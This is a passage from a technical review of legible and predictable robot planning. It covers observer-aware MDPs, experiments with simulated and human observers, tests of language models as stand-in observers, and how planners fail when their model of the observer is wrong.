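The mazes are all small and similar. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström measured the trade-off in nine standard deterministic planning domains. For each of ten problems per domain, they randomly chose one of four candidate goals as the true goal and generated up to 200 plans to reach it. They then compared the most legible plan with the lowest-cost plan. The table gives the most legible plan's score and length as multiples of the lowest-cost plan's, assuming an observer who sees every action in full.

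| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, penalty 0.01 | Length, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
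| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion-detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The caption in the paper swaps the labels for legibility and cost, but the formulas in the text show which is which.

The extra plan length needed for legibility varied widely by domain. In the campus domain, plans 10 percent longer scored 32 percent higher on legibility. In the grid domain, plans 35 percent longer scored only 3 percent higher. In blocks-world, plan length increased sixfold, from an average of about 15 actions for the lowest-cost plan to more than 90. In intrusion-detection, the lowest-cost plan was as legible as any the planner found.

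Persiani and Hellström attribute the extreme lengths in blocks-world and logistics to loops of actions that can raise the score indefinitely. They score a plan by its average legibility over all steps, which encourages such loops. For example, a plan with five ambiguous steps that score 0.5 and ten clear steps that score 1 has an average of 0.83. If the agent adds 85 pointless steps after its goal has become clear, the average rises to 0.98, although the observer learns nothing from them. With the Euclidean penalty in an observer-aware MDP, the agent adds up the penalties instead of averaging them, so an extra step helps only if it lowers the penalties that follow.

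A length penalty of 0.01 per action removed much of this waste. In logistics, plans grew by only 17 percent instead of more than threefold, and still scored 43 percent higher on legibility than the lowest-cost plan. A penalty of 0.1 removed almost all of the extra length but also almost all of the legibility gain, and the largest remaining gain was 8 percent, in the campus domain. Without a penalty, a more thorough search could make plans less practical. When the planner considered 200 plans instead of 100, the average legibility score over all domains rose by only about 8 percent, while the average length rose from 1.47 to 2.09 times that of the lowest-cost plan.

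The trade-off also depends on what the observer can see. Persiani and Hellström simulated observers who miss some of the actions and their details. In intrusion detection, legibility had been impossible to improve, but it could increase by 17 percent when the observer missed 60 percent, with plans that were 35 percent longer. In logistics, the same loss of information reduced the gain from 3.08 to 1.31. They conclude that the gain is difficult to predict for a new domain, so a designer would have to measure the trade-off for each task and observer.

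### When a teammate repays the cost

A detour that makes the agent's goal clearer lowers task performance if the observer only watches, but it can improve the team's performance if the observer is a teammate who can use the information. Suppose that in the running example a follower immediately heads for the goal it considers more likely, and the team loses w points if that goal is wrong. If the leader goes straight, the follower has to guess, and the team loses w/2 points on average. If the leader goes left, the follower correctly chooses A, but the team loses 1 point from the detour. The detour is therefore worthwhile if w is greater than 2. The task then determines the value of legibility, so the designer doesn't have to invent a weight for it.

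*Teammates, Am I Clear?* tests whether this happens. Faria, Melo and Paiva paired a leader that knew the order of the team's targets with a follower that had to infer the next target from the leader's movements. The follower always used an ordinary policy, while the leader used either an ordinary policy or a legible one trained with the PoLMDP reward. That reward has no separate term for the team's speed, so any time saved is a side effect of clearer behaviour.

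In the first task, two agents had to collect six food items, and neither could pick up an item alone. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations per type of leader on each of seven grid sizes. On the 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, the legible leader's team was only one step faster on average (38 steps against 39, and 54 against 55), and the difference was not significant. On the other five grids, from 6 × 6 to 20 × 20, the team was significantly faster.

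The follower also recognised the next item sooner, by half a step to one step per item on grids up to 8 × 8 and by about 8 to 17 steps on larger ones. The difference was significant on every grid except the smallest. On a larger grid, the leader has more room to choose a route that distinguishes its target from the others, and a follower that heads for the wrong item wastes more time.

In the second task, two hunters pursued seven prey that kept as far from them as possible. Faria and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each combination of leader and grid size.

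| Grid | Steps with ordinary leader | Steps with legible leader | How much sooner the follower recognised the next prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | about 113 | about 90 | About 1 to 2.5 steps |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 | About 1 to 2.5 steps |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 | No clear difference |

On the smallest grid, the legible leader cut the team's time by a fifth. On the 15 × 15 grid, the follower still recognised the next prey sooner, but the team finished no faster. Unlike food items, prey move while the leader takes a roundabout route. Faria and colleagues suggest that on larger grids a direct chase gives the prey less opportunity to cluster, which offsets the benefit of the clearer signal.

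These followers were programs that inferred the target by Bayes' rule, so they suited a leader whose reward models much the same kind of inference. The results show that when a teammate reads the signals as intended, legibility can make up for the performance lost to the detour. If the teammate misreads them, the detour lowers performance without any benefit.

Faria and colleagues propose that a leader switch between the two kinds of behaviour. In the pursuit task, it could act legibly while the prey are spread out and take the direct route once they begin to cluster. A fixed weight cannot produce this switch, because the value of informing the follower changes during the chase.

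## Tests with human observers

Human observers may not reason like the simulated followers in those team tasks. In most experiments with people, participants saw a robot in a maze from above and guessed either its next move or its goal.

### Guessing the next move

Lepers and colleagues tested their predictable policies on 20 people, using the seven mazes of corridors and rooms. The robot's goal was visible throughout. At each step, the participant pressed one of four arrow keys to predict the robot's next move. The robot then followed its policy regardless of the guess, and the participant kept guessing until the robot reached its goal.

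Each participant watched three robots of different colours. The *random-tie* robot always took a shortest route and chose at random between equally good moves. The *fixed-habit* robot also took a shortest route, but broke ties in a fixed order, such as right before down. The *predictable* robot followed the pOAMDP policy, which minimises the number of wrong guesses expected under the model. The fixed-habit robot is the more realistic baseline, since planning programs in practice often select certain actions over others when several are equally good.

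The participants practiced for about a minute, then saw each robot in all seven mazes before moving on to the next. The order of the robots and mazes varied, except that the largest maze always came fourth. Lepers and colleagues discarded the first guess in each maze and excluded one participant whose response times were unusually long. The table compares the other 19 participants' average number of errors with the number the model predicted.

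| Maze | Random ties: model | Random ties: people | Fixed habit: model | Fixed habit: people | Predictable: model | Predictable: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 (largest) | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
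| 7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Sum | 28.6 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 13.9 | 10.3 |

The last row is the sum of the rows above it. The paper gives somewhat lower totals for people (30.5, 16.4 and 9.7), which do not match its rows.

In every maze, people made fewer errors with the predictable robot than with the random-tie robot. They also made fewer errors overall with the predictable robot than with the fixed-habit robot, but only because of the largest maze, where they averaged 2.3 errors with the predictable robot and 10.1 with the fixed-habit robot. In the other six mazes together, they made 8.0 errors with the predictable robot and 7.1 with the fixed-habit robot.

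The gap in the largest maze is too wide to be chance variation in a small sample, but Lepers and colleagues designed that maze, with its many small rooms, to make a fixed habit less useful to the observer. They consider complex mazes closer to realistic settings. However, one maze cannot show how often a real building would give the same result.

The predictable robot needed 191 steps for all seven mazes, compared with 187 for the other two. People guessed its moves faster, taking about 335 milliseconds per move, compared with 400 for the fixed-habit robot and 500 for the random-tie robot. In the largest maze, the times were 310, 437 and 482 milliseconds.

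### Habits, straight lines and hasty guesses

For the random-tie robot, the model predicts the minimum number of errors an observer can make on average, since no observer can guess a random choice between two moves correctly more than half of the time. People made only 3.5 errors more than this minimum over 187 moves, so they mostly understood which moves made sense for an efficient robot.

People can make fewer errors than the model predicts for the fixed-habit robot, because someone who knew its order of preference could guess every move. In the first five mazes, the model, whose observer never learns a habit, predicted 10.8 errors, but people made 4.6. Lepers and colleagues conclude that the participants learned the habit very quickly.

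The participants may have learned that the robot crosses an open room in a straight line until it reaches a wall, which is a simpler pattern than an order of preference and holds for all four orders used. The experimenters drew one of these orders at random before each maze, so a preference for right over down in one maze was not a reliable guide to the next.

In the room with 15 shortest routes, the modelled observer makes fewer errors if the robot heads for the closer wall. An observer who guesses the first move at random and then expects a straight line makes half an error on average, whichever wall the robot heads for. But she has to guess again in every new room, so a route through fewer rooms still helps her. This would explain why the predictable robot had a large advantage only in the maze with many rooms.

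The predictable policy also allowed two tied routes in the third and fifth mazes, where people made more errors than with the fixed-habit robot (1.7 against 1.0, and 1.4 against 0.6). The planner did not favor taking the same route every time because it assumes an observer who cannot learn from consistency.

Lepers and colleagues also mapped where the errors occurred. With the predictable robot, people made most of their mistakes near the start, where the robot commits to a route. They also tended to make mistakes when it changed direction, and sometimes guessed wrong in cells where only one move was sensible according to the model.

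A likely reason is that people were guessing several steps ahead. Some participants said afterwards that they did this and could not correct their guesses when the robot did something else. The response times support this account. In corridors, many answers came in under 150 milliseconds, which Lepers and colleagues treat as reflexes that a person has no time to change. After an unexpected move, people took longer over the next few guesses. One unexpected move can thus cause two errors, although the second step is unambiguous under the model.

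Some of these errors may come from the task itself, which required participants to guess at every step and gave them nothing else to do. A person who shares a corridor with a robot doesn't have to keep guessing and usually has her own work to do.

### How predictable a robot seems

After the seven mazes with each robot, the participants rated three statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

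| Statement | Random ties | Fixed habit | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was easy to anticipate | 3.75 | 4.85 | 5.35 |
| Its decisions seemed generally logical | 4.90 | 5.80 | 5.25 |
| Some of its decisions surprised me | 5.40 | 5.10 | 4.50 |

The only difference Lepers and colleagues regard as clear is that the random-tie robot was harder to anticipate than the other two. They treat a difference as significant when the standard-error bars do not overlap. This rule is lenient, since for two separate groups of equal size and spread, bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16. But every participant rated all three robots, so comparing each person's own ratings might have revealed differences that are not visible in the averages.

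At the end, the participants ranked the robots. In the 19 complete rankings for ease of anticipation, the predictable robot came first 11 times and the fixed-habit robot seven times. For logic, the predictable robot came first in 11 of 20 rankings but last in six, while the fixed-habit robot came last in three. Lepers and colleagues suggest that the fixed-habit robot seemed slightly more logical because it always took a shortest route. Participants often called the predictable robot's first choice surprising, especially in the largest maze, even though they made far fewer errors with it there.

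How predictable a robot seems can differ from how well people actually predict it. Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021), in *Data underlying the article*, treat these as separate facets of predictability. They showed people videos of a robot's responses. In some videos, viewers could see what the robot was responding to. In others they could not, either because there was no cause or because the experimenters had hidden it. When viewers could not see a cause, they rated the robot as more unpredictable and less competent. They rated it as less competent partly because it seemed unpredictable.

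The pOAMDP's reward concerns only the first facet, the number of wrong guesses. Lepers and colleagues note that the two facets do not always align and that the better target depends on the scenario. Correct guesses matter most around an industrial robot, while the impression may matter more for a social one. Schadenberg and colleagues add that some unpredictability can make a social robot more engaging and lead people to credit it with a mind. Conversely, if a robot takes a long corridor for a reason its observers cannot see, they may predict its moves correctly but consider it less competent.

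### Guessing the goal

Faria and colleagues tested whether a robot's goal is easier for people to infer from PoLMDP, a legible policy, than from an optimal one. They recruited 150 people online, most of whom had little or no experience with robots. Each person watched ten short videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas, and saw either only PoLMDP behaviour or only optimal behaviour. Participants stopped each video when they thought they knew the goal, named it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The experimenters presented the task as a guessing game with a score for fast, correct answers.

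| Measure | PoLMDP | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 85% | about 70% |
| Average time | 15.67 s | 18.22 s |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Random guessing would give 17 percent correct answers, so people could usually identify the goal from optimal behaviour too. However, the legible policy halved the share of wrong answers.

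The reported significance test for accuracy (χ² = 48.9) seems to treat all 1,500 answers as independent, although each person gave ten of them. This exaggerates the certainty but probably doesn't change the conclusion. Even if each person's ten answers carried only as much information as one, χ² would be about 4.9, still above the usual threshold of 3.84. The result also depends partly on which mazes and goals the experimenters included, because they drew the videos from a pool of only 37 for each policy.

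The timing result is harder to interpret because Faria and colleagues recorded the full length of the video as the response time for every wrong answer. The policy with more wrong answers therefore gets a longer average time even if people stop the videos equally early. For example, if the videos lasted 30 seconds and people who answered correctly stopped after 13 seconds under both policies, the averages would be about 15.6 and 18.1 seconds, almost exactly the reported figures. The study shows that people identified the goal more reliably, but not that they recognised it earlier.

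It also compares PoLMDP only with an ordinary optimal policy. A test against the legible MDP, which tracks the observer's accumulated belief, would be needed to show whether PoLMDP's simpler reward makes the robot harder for people to read.

### Evidence for the Bayesian observer

The PoLMDP study doesn't directly test its observer model, because a legible policy can work even if the model describes people's reasoning only roughly. Baker and colleagues tested that model directly in their maze experiments, where people's ratings closely matched the beliefs computed for a Bayesian observer who allows for a change of goal.

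This close match holds for the average viewer. Baker and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings and averaged them over 16 people before comparing them with the models. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so the match does not mean that the model predicts what any one person believes, which matters because a robot usually deals with one particular person.

The films also made the observers' task easier than it would be in practice. A line behind the moving dot showed its whole path, so viewers did not have to remember earlier moves. A pedestrian who glances up halfway through has no such line. The Bayesian observer in an OAMDP likewise takes every move into account, but a viewer with a poor memory might rely more on the latest move, as PoLMDP assumes.

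Before the second experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists were not sure how the creatures in the films decided where to go. They suggest that this wording or the greater difficulty of the task may have made the best-fitting β lower than in the first experiment. If the wording did contribute, what people hear about a robot beforehand could change how much they infer from its movements.

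### Beyond the view from above

People in a room with a robot see it from where they are, unlike an observer looking down on a maze, who sees every alternative route and knows all the possible goals. Faria and colleagues describe an earlier experiment they ran in which a robot served cups of water to groups of three people, who did not know whom it would serve next. When the robot moved only for efficiency, people sometimes misjudged whose turn it was and got in each other's way. They worked together better when it moved legibly, but some legible movements also caused confusion because, from a participant's seat, the robot seemed to be reaching for someone else.

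In a follow-up, Faria and colleagues planned the movements for all the viewpoints at once, and people in an online study predicted the robot's target better. They also report that Dragan and colleagues had people and a robot fill orders together in a mock coffee shop, and that people found the robot easier and more efficient to work with when its movements were legible than when they were more efficient. These experiments concern arm movements rather than MDP policies, but unlike the maze studies, they test whether people can use the information while doing their own part of a job.

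Several newer papers measure their results with simulated observers, including *Teammates, Am I Clear?* and the 2025 work of Lepers and colleagues on partly hidden agents. *The Mirror Agent Model* reports the ratio of the adjusted policy's legibility to the optimal policy's, with both scores computed by a model. Since the planner optimises against a similar model, a ratio above 1 mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

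### Language models as stand-in observers

Human studies are too slow for a planner to run one for every plan it considers. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether a language model could judge a robot's behaviour in a person's place. They wrote 20 short descriptions, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory (meant to hide the goal). In one, a robot picks up a block it must take to one of two places, then steps towards the one on the left. The question was whether the observer would find this legible.

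Verma and colleagues asked the questions of 100 people, 20 for each setting, and of the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo available in late 2023. For most combinations, at least 69 percent of people answered correctly, but they did worse on legibility and predictability in a package-delivery setting. GPT-4's results were close to theirs, which matters more than correctness when a model stands in for a human observer. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), GPT-4's results were 0.04 from people's results and 0.30 from the correct answers.

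However, this measure compares overall distributions, so two observers who are right equally often, but about different robots, would also score 0. The descriptions defined the property in question, so the test partly measures how well a reader applies a definition, which a person watching a robot does not have.

The agreement did not hold when Verma and colleagues changed the descriptions. GPT-4 made more errors when they added irrelevant details, such as a mention of a label with the words "Not a Legible Agent". When they added that the human observer could not see the robot, which makes "can't say" the correct answer, GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 cases. This failure matters for planning with partly hidden agents, because such planning depends on what an observer concludes from the moves she can see.

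In a third test, Verma and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question ten times, and its answers switched between yes and no. The result they highlight comes from the setting that makes the model's output most random, so some switching was to be expected. A planner would normally use a less random setting.

These models are now three years old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The modified descriptions are still a useful check for any model meant to replace human observers, because good results on the original descriptions did not reveal the problem.

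Verma and colleagues also filmed a real robot performing the block task and showed the video to 20 more people. Ninety percent judged its movement legible, and 85 percent still did when the robot carried the misleading label in print too small to read. When the experimenters blurred the robot, 75 percent answered "can't say" and the rest "no". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged the clear video correctly. It answered that it could not see the robot acting in the blurred video, but still answered the legibility question incorrectly.

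## When the assumed observer model is wrong

A person watching a robot may expect more mistakes than the planner assumes, think of a goal that is not on the planner's list, or look away at the wrong moment. The planner still computes a belief for her at every step and gets no sign that it is wrong, because an observer-aware MDP assumes that her model is known and that she is passive. Some errors in the observer model only weaken the intended signal, but others turn it into evidence for the wrong goal.

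### The wrong rationality parameter

In the running example, the planner assumes β = 1 and expects a left move to raise the observer's belief in A from 0.50 to 0.88. If her true β is 0.25, the move multiplies the odds of A by only e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so her belief rises to 0.62. The table shows how this affects the planner's calculation when λ = 2.

| After a left move | Planner's model (β = 1) | Real observer (β = 0.25) |
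|---|---|---|
| Belief in A | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Improvement in the Euclidean distance | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| The same, multiplied by λ | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Loss of task reward | 1 | 1 |
| Net result | +0.08 | −0.65 |

The planner takes the detour because its observer model predicts a small net gain, but with this observer the detour produces a net loss. λ would have to be above about 5.8 to justify it.

The opposite error makes the agent signal too little. If λ = 1.6 and the true β is 2, the planner values the signal at 0.86 points and goes straight. The observer would have drawn a stronger conclusion than the planner assumed, making the signal worth 1.09 points, so the detour would have been the better choice.

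Because the example is symmetric, a wrong β changes how much the observer learns but not which goal she favours. In other problems it can also change which goal she favours. Suppose the agent has three moves. Under goal A, the move it takes is 1 point worse than the other two, which are both optimal. Under goal B, the same move is 1.5 points worse than the best move, and the third move is 10 points worse than the best. With β = 2, seeing the move raises the observer's belief in A from 0.50 to 0.57. With β = 1, it lowers the belief to 0.46, because an observer who expects more mistakes gives relatively more weight to how many good alternatives the agent passed up. Action predictability avoids this problem when the observer sees everything, since it uses only the ranking of the actions.

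Distraction is one reason for a low β. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model an inattentive pedestrian with a high softmax temperature, so that a completely distracted one considers every intention equally likely. In their experiment on distraction, 45 people walked up and down a hallway past an oncoming robot. Legible motion still helped distracted people move smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this. The experiment measured how people moved and felt, so it does not show which β would describe their inferences.

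A high temperature is also only one way to describe distraction. An observer with β = 0.25 sees every move but learns little from each, so she needs four left moves to learn as much as the assumed observer learns from one. A different kind of distracted observer, such as someone looking at her phone, may not see any of the four.

### A goal missing from the list

Now suppose β is right, but the observer also thinks the goal could be C, with Q-values of −5 for going straight, −4 for left and −8 for right. At first, she considers the three goals equally likely. The planner knows only about A and B.

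| Action | Belief in A, planner's model | Belief in A, real observer | Belief in B, real observer | Belief in C, real observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Left | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

An agent bound for C would go left with probability 0.72, while one bound for A would do so with probability 0.26. The left move rules out B, as intended, but it is stronger evidence for C than for A. The observer's belief in A falls from 0.33 to 0.26, whereas the ordinary efficient move would have raised it to 0.42. The agent therefore gives up a point of task reward and misleads her. A second left move would lower her belief in A to 0.11, although in the planner's model it would rise to 0.98.

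This can happen even when the observer considers C less likely than A or B. If she gives C a prior of more than about 0.15 and divides the rest equally between A and B, going straight leaves her with a higher belief in A than going left does.

The reverse mistake does less harm in this example. If the planner includes C but the observer has never thought of it, the agent goes straight and the observer stays undecided between A and B. In other layouts, an extra goal could make the agent take a detour to rule out something the observer never considered. Adding the random type gives some protection against missing goals because it makes the planner less likely to choose wasteful moves. But a random agent goes left with probability only 0.33, so the random type understates how well a real but unlisted goal can explain a move to the left.

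The types in an observer model can also differ in something the observer is not trying to infer. A car that accelerates to show that the crossing is far away does not help a pedestrian who is wondering whether it has seen her. Goyal and colleagues tested a similar mismatch in another hallway study with 45 people. Legible robots usually show their destination, but someone walking towards a robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. Its destination is hardly in doubt, because an efficient path to one end of a corridor makes no sense for the other end. A planner that tries to convey the destination can therefore do little more than choose an efficient path.

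Participants walked back and forth along the hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while the robot travelled in the opposite direction. All versions of the robot used the same control method, so the comparison isolated the effect of what each tried to convey. Participants moved more smoothly when the robot conveyed the passing side, particularly when it updated that side as they approached. They also rated it as more competent and less mentally and physically demanding. This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of types matters to people, but it comes from one robot in one hallway, using continuous motion control rather than an MDP policy.

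### Obstacles that only the robot knows about

The observer interprets a robot's moves using her own model of what it can do and what is in its way. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) explains that when her model differs from the robot's, the robot's best plan may be suboptimal in hers, so it looks to her like a poor choice.

Suppose that in the running example, rubble that only the robot can detect blocks the ways straight ahead and to the right. The robot is bound for B and has to go left. If the planner assumes that the observer knows about the rubble, it predicts that she will learn nothing from this move, because a robot bound for A would also have to go left. But she doesn't know about the rubble, so her belief in A rises to 0.88. If she also considers the random type and initially finds all three explanations equally likely, she gives the random type a probability of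 0.53 and may conclude that the robot has broken down.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* shows how a planner can allow for a known difference between the observer's model and its own. A robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The commander may think the robot is heading for any of the rooms, and the map does not show the obstacles that the robot detects. The robot therefore computes legibility on the commander's map and costs on its own map, which includes the obstacles. Its most legible plan crosses some obstacles that the lowest-cost plan avoids, because this keeps it further from the other rooms. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the robot is right about what the commander's map shows.

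Explicable planning depends even more directly on this estimate, since its purpose is to meet the observer's expectations. Suppose a robot gives up reward to stay away from a cliff edge, on the assumption that the observer expects it to slip. If the observer knows that the robot grips well, this behavior will look strange.

### Moves that the observer misses

A planner may assume that the observer saw a move when she was looking elsewhere. If she sees the left move with probability p and her belief otherwise stays at 0.50, the expected improvement is 0.54p. With λ = 2, the detour is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.93, so the agent should go straight even if she misses only one move in ten.

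The error also affects later decisions. After one left move, the planner estimates the observer's belief at 0.88. A second left move would improve the Euclidean distance by only 0.14, which is not worth a point of task reward, so the agent stops signalling. But if the observer missed the first move, the second would have been her first evidence. PoLMDP avoids this mistake because it has no memory of earlier moves and rewards the same move equally each time. This lack of memory is usually a weakness, but here it provides some protection.

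The partially observable model of Lepers and colleagues lets the observer miss moves but assumes the agent knows which ones she missed. A planner can also use the wrong probability that the observer sees the agent. In their maze with two paths, a planner that assumed perfect sight would choose the wrong path for an observer who sees the agent only half the time. The simulations did not measure how much worse that path would be.

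Some policies also depend on fine details of the observer's assumed belief. If the observer has looked away, or doesn't infer anything from an empty corridor, an agent that keeps returning to a visible cell wastes time.

### An observer who expects signals

Most legibility planners assume the observer thinks the agent is only trying to complete its task. Miura and Zilberstein call this the *keyhole* setting. An observer who knows that the agent is trying to be legible will interpret its behavior differently.

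If the agent is cooperative, an observer who knows it is trying to be legible can learn more from its moves. Suppose she knows that the agent maximises its task reward plus twice the legibility reward, and expects softmax choices based on this total with β = 1. She then expects an agent bound for A to go left with probability 0.51 and an agent bound for B to do so with probability 0.01. After a left move, her belief in A is 0.98 instead of the 0.88 the planner predicted. Because the planner underestimates the signal, the agent will at worst signal for longer than necessary.

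An observer can misread an agent when it expects signals that the agent doesn't send. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) analyses this problem in the reverse case, where a robot learns what a person wants by watching her. A *literal* demonstrator simply acts well, while a *pedagogic* one chooses actions that will inform a literal reader, who assumes the demonstrator is literal. A pedagogic reader assumes the demonstrator is pedagogic.

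In their example, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but must work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator chooses either surface with equal probability, while a pedagogic one always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely beforehand and the demonstrator walks on the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal demonstrator then assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A robot that assumes a pedagogic demonstrator is certain that the grass is forbidden, and is wrong whenever a literal demonstrator chose the pavement although the grass was allowed.

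Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds for every task in which the two parties share the same payoff. Write U(D, R) for the payoff of demonstrator D with reader R, where 0 stands for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

$$U(D_1,R_1)\ \ge\ U(D_1,R_0)\ \ge\ U(D_0,R_0)\ \ge\ U(D_0,R_1).$$

The proof has three steps. R₁ is by definition the best reader for D₁, which gives the first inequality. D₁ does at least as well as D₀ with a literal reader, because D₁ aims to inform that reader. R₀ is the best reader for D₀. Therefore, reading a teacher literally is never worse than reading an ordinary person as a teacher.

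With the roles exchanged, D is the robot and R is the person watching it. A legible robot with a literal observer corresponds to the second-best pair, and an observer who correctly expects signals can only improve the result. The worst pair is an ordinary efficient robot with a person who expects it to signal. For example, someone who has learned that a serving robot swings wide for the outer tables may think it is heading for the middle one when it takes a direct path. A robot that is legible only some of the time could cause this misunderstanding.

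However, the exchange weakens the proof, because the proof requires the reader to respond in the best possible way. That is a reasonable design goal for a robot but a strong assumption about a person.

Milli and Dragan also tested the ordering on data from 60 people who moved through gridworlds with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Ordinary players only collected points, while teachers knew that a learner would watch them and that they would share in its earnings. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic reader inferred the rules from ordinary players significantly less accurately than a literal reader did from teachers.

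Unexpectedly, the literal reader also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant. The pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic reader's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal reader's hardly changed. That drop does not explain the whole gap, so people must also differ from the model in other ways. For legibility planners, a more sophisticated model of the other party can therefore be more fragile, even when it comes from careful psychological research.

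### Tests with a mismatched observer

To measure robustness, researchers would need to plan for one observer and evaluate the policy with another, which few have done. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, simulated observers missed between 0 and 80 percent of the actions and their details, but the planner was always given the correct percentage. The results show how legible a plan can be for each observer, but they do not measure the effect of planning for the wrong one.

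Results on logistics problems allow a rough estimate of what happens when a planner wrongly assumes that the observer sees everything. For an observer who does see everything, the most legible plans were 3.21 times as long as the lowest-cost plans. For an observer who misses 20 percent, the most legible plans were only 1.44 times as long as the lowest-cost plans and scored 1.70 times as high on legibility. A planner that chose from the same candidates but wrongly assumed full sight would still produce the much longer plans. For the actual observer, these could score at most 1.70 times as high as the lowest-cost plans, because no candidate scores higher.

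The closest to a direct test of a wrong observer model is Faria and colleagues' comparison of PoLMDP with the legible MDP. Neither method lost much when scored with the other's measure of legibility. But both measures are computed from exponentials of the same Q-values and use the same list of goals, so the comparison covers only small errors in the observer model.

In the PoLMDP paper's online study, the method also helped real people identify the goal, although its simple observer model does not describe their reasoning exactly. However, the participants could see all six coloured areas and the whole maze, and the experimenters had told them to guess the destination. This set-up removed most of the errors described above, leaving differences in β and in how people combine evidence.

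### Planning for several observers

A planner that is unsure about the observer can consider several models and weight them by their probability. In the running example, it might give probability q to the observer who also thinks of C and 1 − q to the one who considers only A and B. The expected improvement from going left is then

$$0.54\,(1-q)-0.30\,q,$$

because the left move increases the Euclidean distance for the observer who thinks of C from 0.73 to 1.03, compared with going straight. With λ = 2, the improvement has to exceed 0.5 to be worth the lost point. This holds only if q is below about 0.05. If the planner ignored the task reward, it would go left for any q below about 0.64. A planner that guards against the worst case would go straight in both situations.

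The computation is manageable in a tree search, since the planner can update each observer's belief along every branch. It is much harder on a grid of beliefs, because each extra model multiplies the number of combinations. The method also fails if none of the models is close to the truth. While the observer is passive, the agent never learns which model is right, so q stays the same however long the observer watches.

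*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) applies a related idea to explicability. It scores a plan using a belief over the models the person might hold, and lets her expectations change as she watches the robot. The paper states that the method does not work when the person's models are of a different kind from the robot's, so it does not cover someone who thinks about the task in other terms.

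Several people may also be watching from different places. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi et al., 2026) assigns each observer a region she can see. For cooperative observers, the planner computes each legibility score from only the visible part of the path, giving more weight to its early stages, and adds up the weighted scores. If an observer sees nothing, the formula sets her belief in the true goal to 0, although by Bayes' rule she would keep her prior. This further rewards the robot for being seen by everyone. Maximising the sum can still leave one observer poorly informed while informing the others, so a designer who needs everyone to understand would have to maximise the lowest score instead.

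Faria and colleagues addressed a related problem in the follow-up to their water-serving study by correcting for observers' viewpoints. Their method builds on work by Nikolaidis and colleagues and requires the robot to know where everyone is and which way they are facing. It does not help when people see the movement well but have a different goal in mind.

### Learning the model from observers

A designer can fit the observer model to the beliefs people report instead of assuming it. If an observer reports a belief of 0.62 in A after one left move, the planner can calculate that β is about 0.25, provided that the rest of the model is right. However, an observer with β = 1 who gives goal C a prior of 0.08 would report the same number. These two observers call for opposite behaviour, because a second left move raises the first observer's belief in A to 0.73 but lowers the second observer's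 to 0.43.

Asking about B would distinguish the two observers, since the first gives it a probability of 0.38 and the second only 0.08. Asking people how likely they think each goal is, with "something else" as an option, is therefore much more informative than asking only about the true goal.

An observer model can also be wrong because it was fitted to the wrong quantity. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two types and three actions, one of which is ambiguous. One model makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as its rival does, because it predicts the common, unambiguous actions better. But when it sees the ambiguous action, it considers both types equally likely, while the rival favours the type that chose that action more often. When both models infer the types from the actions, the better predictor gives the true types a joint probability of 0.125 and the worse one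 0.148. (The paper prints too high an exponent for the second figure, but the conclusion holds.) A legibility planner should therefore check its observer model against the conclusions that people draw, not only against an agent's actions.

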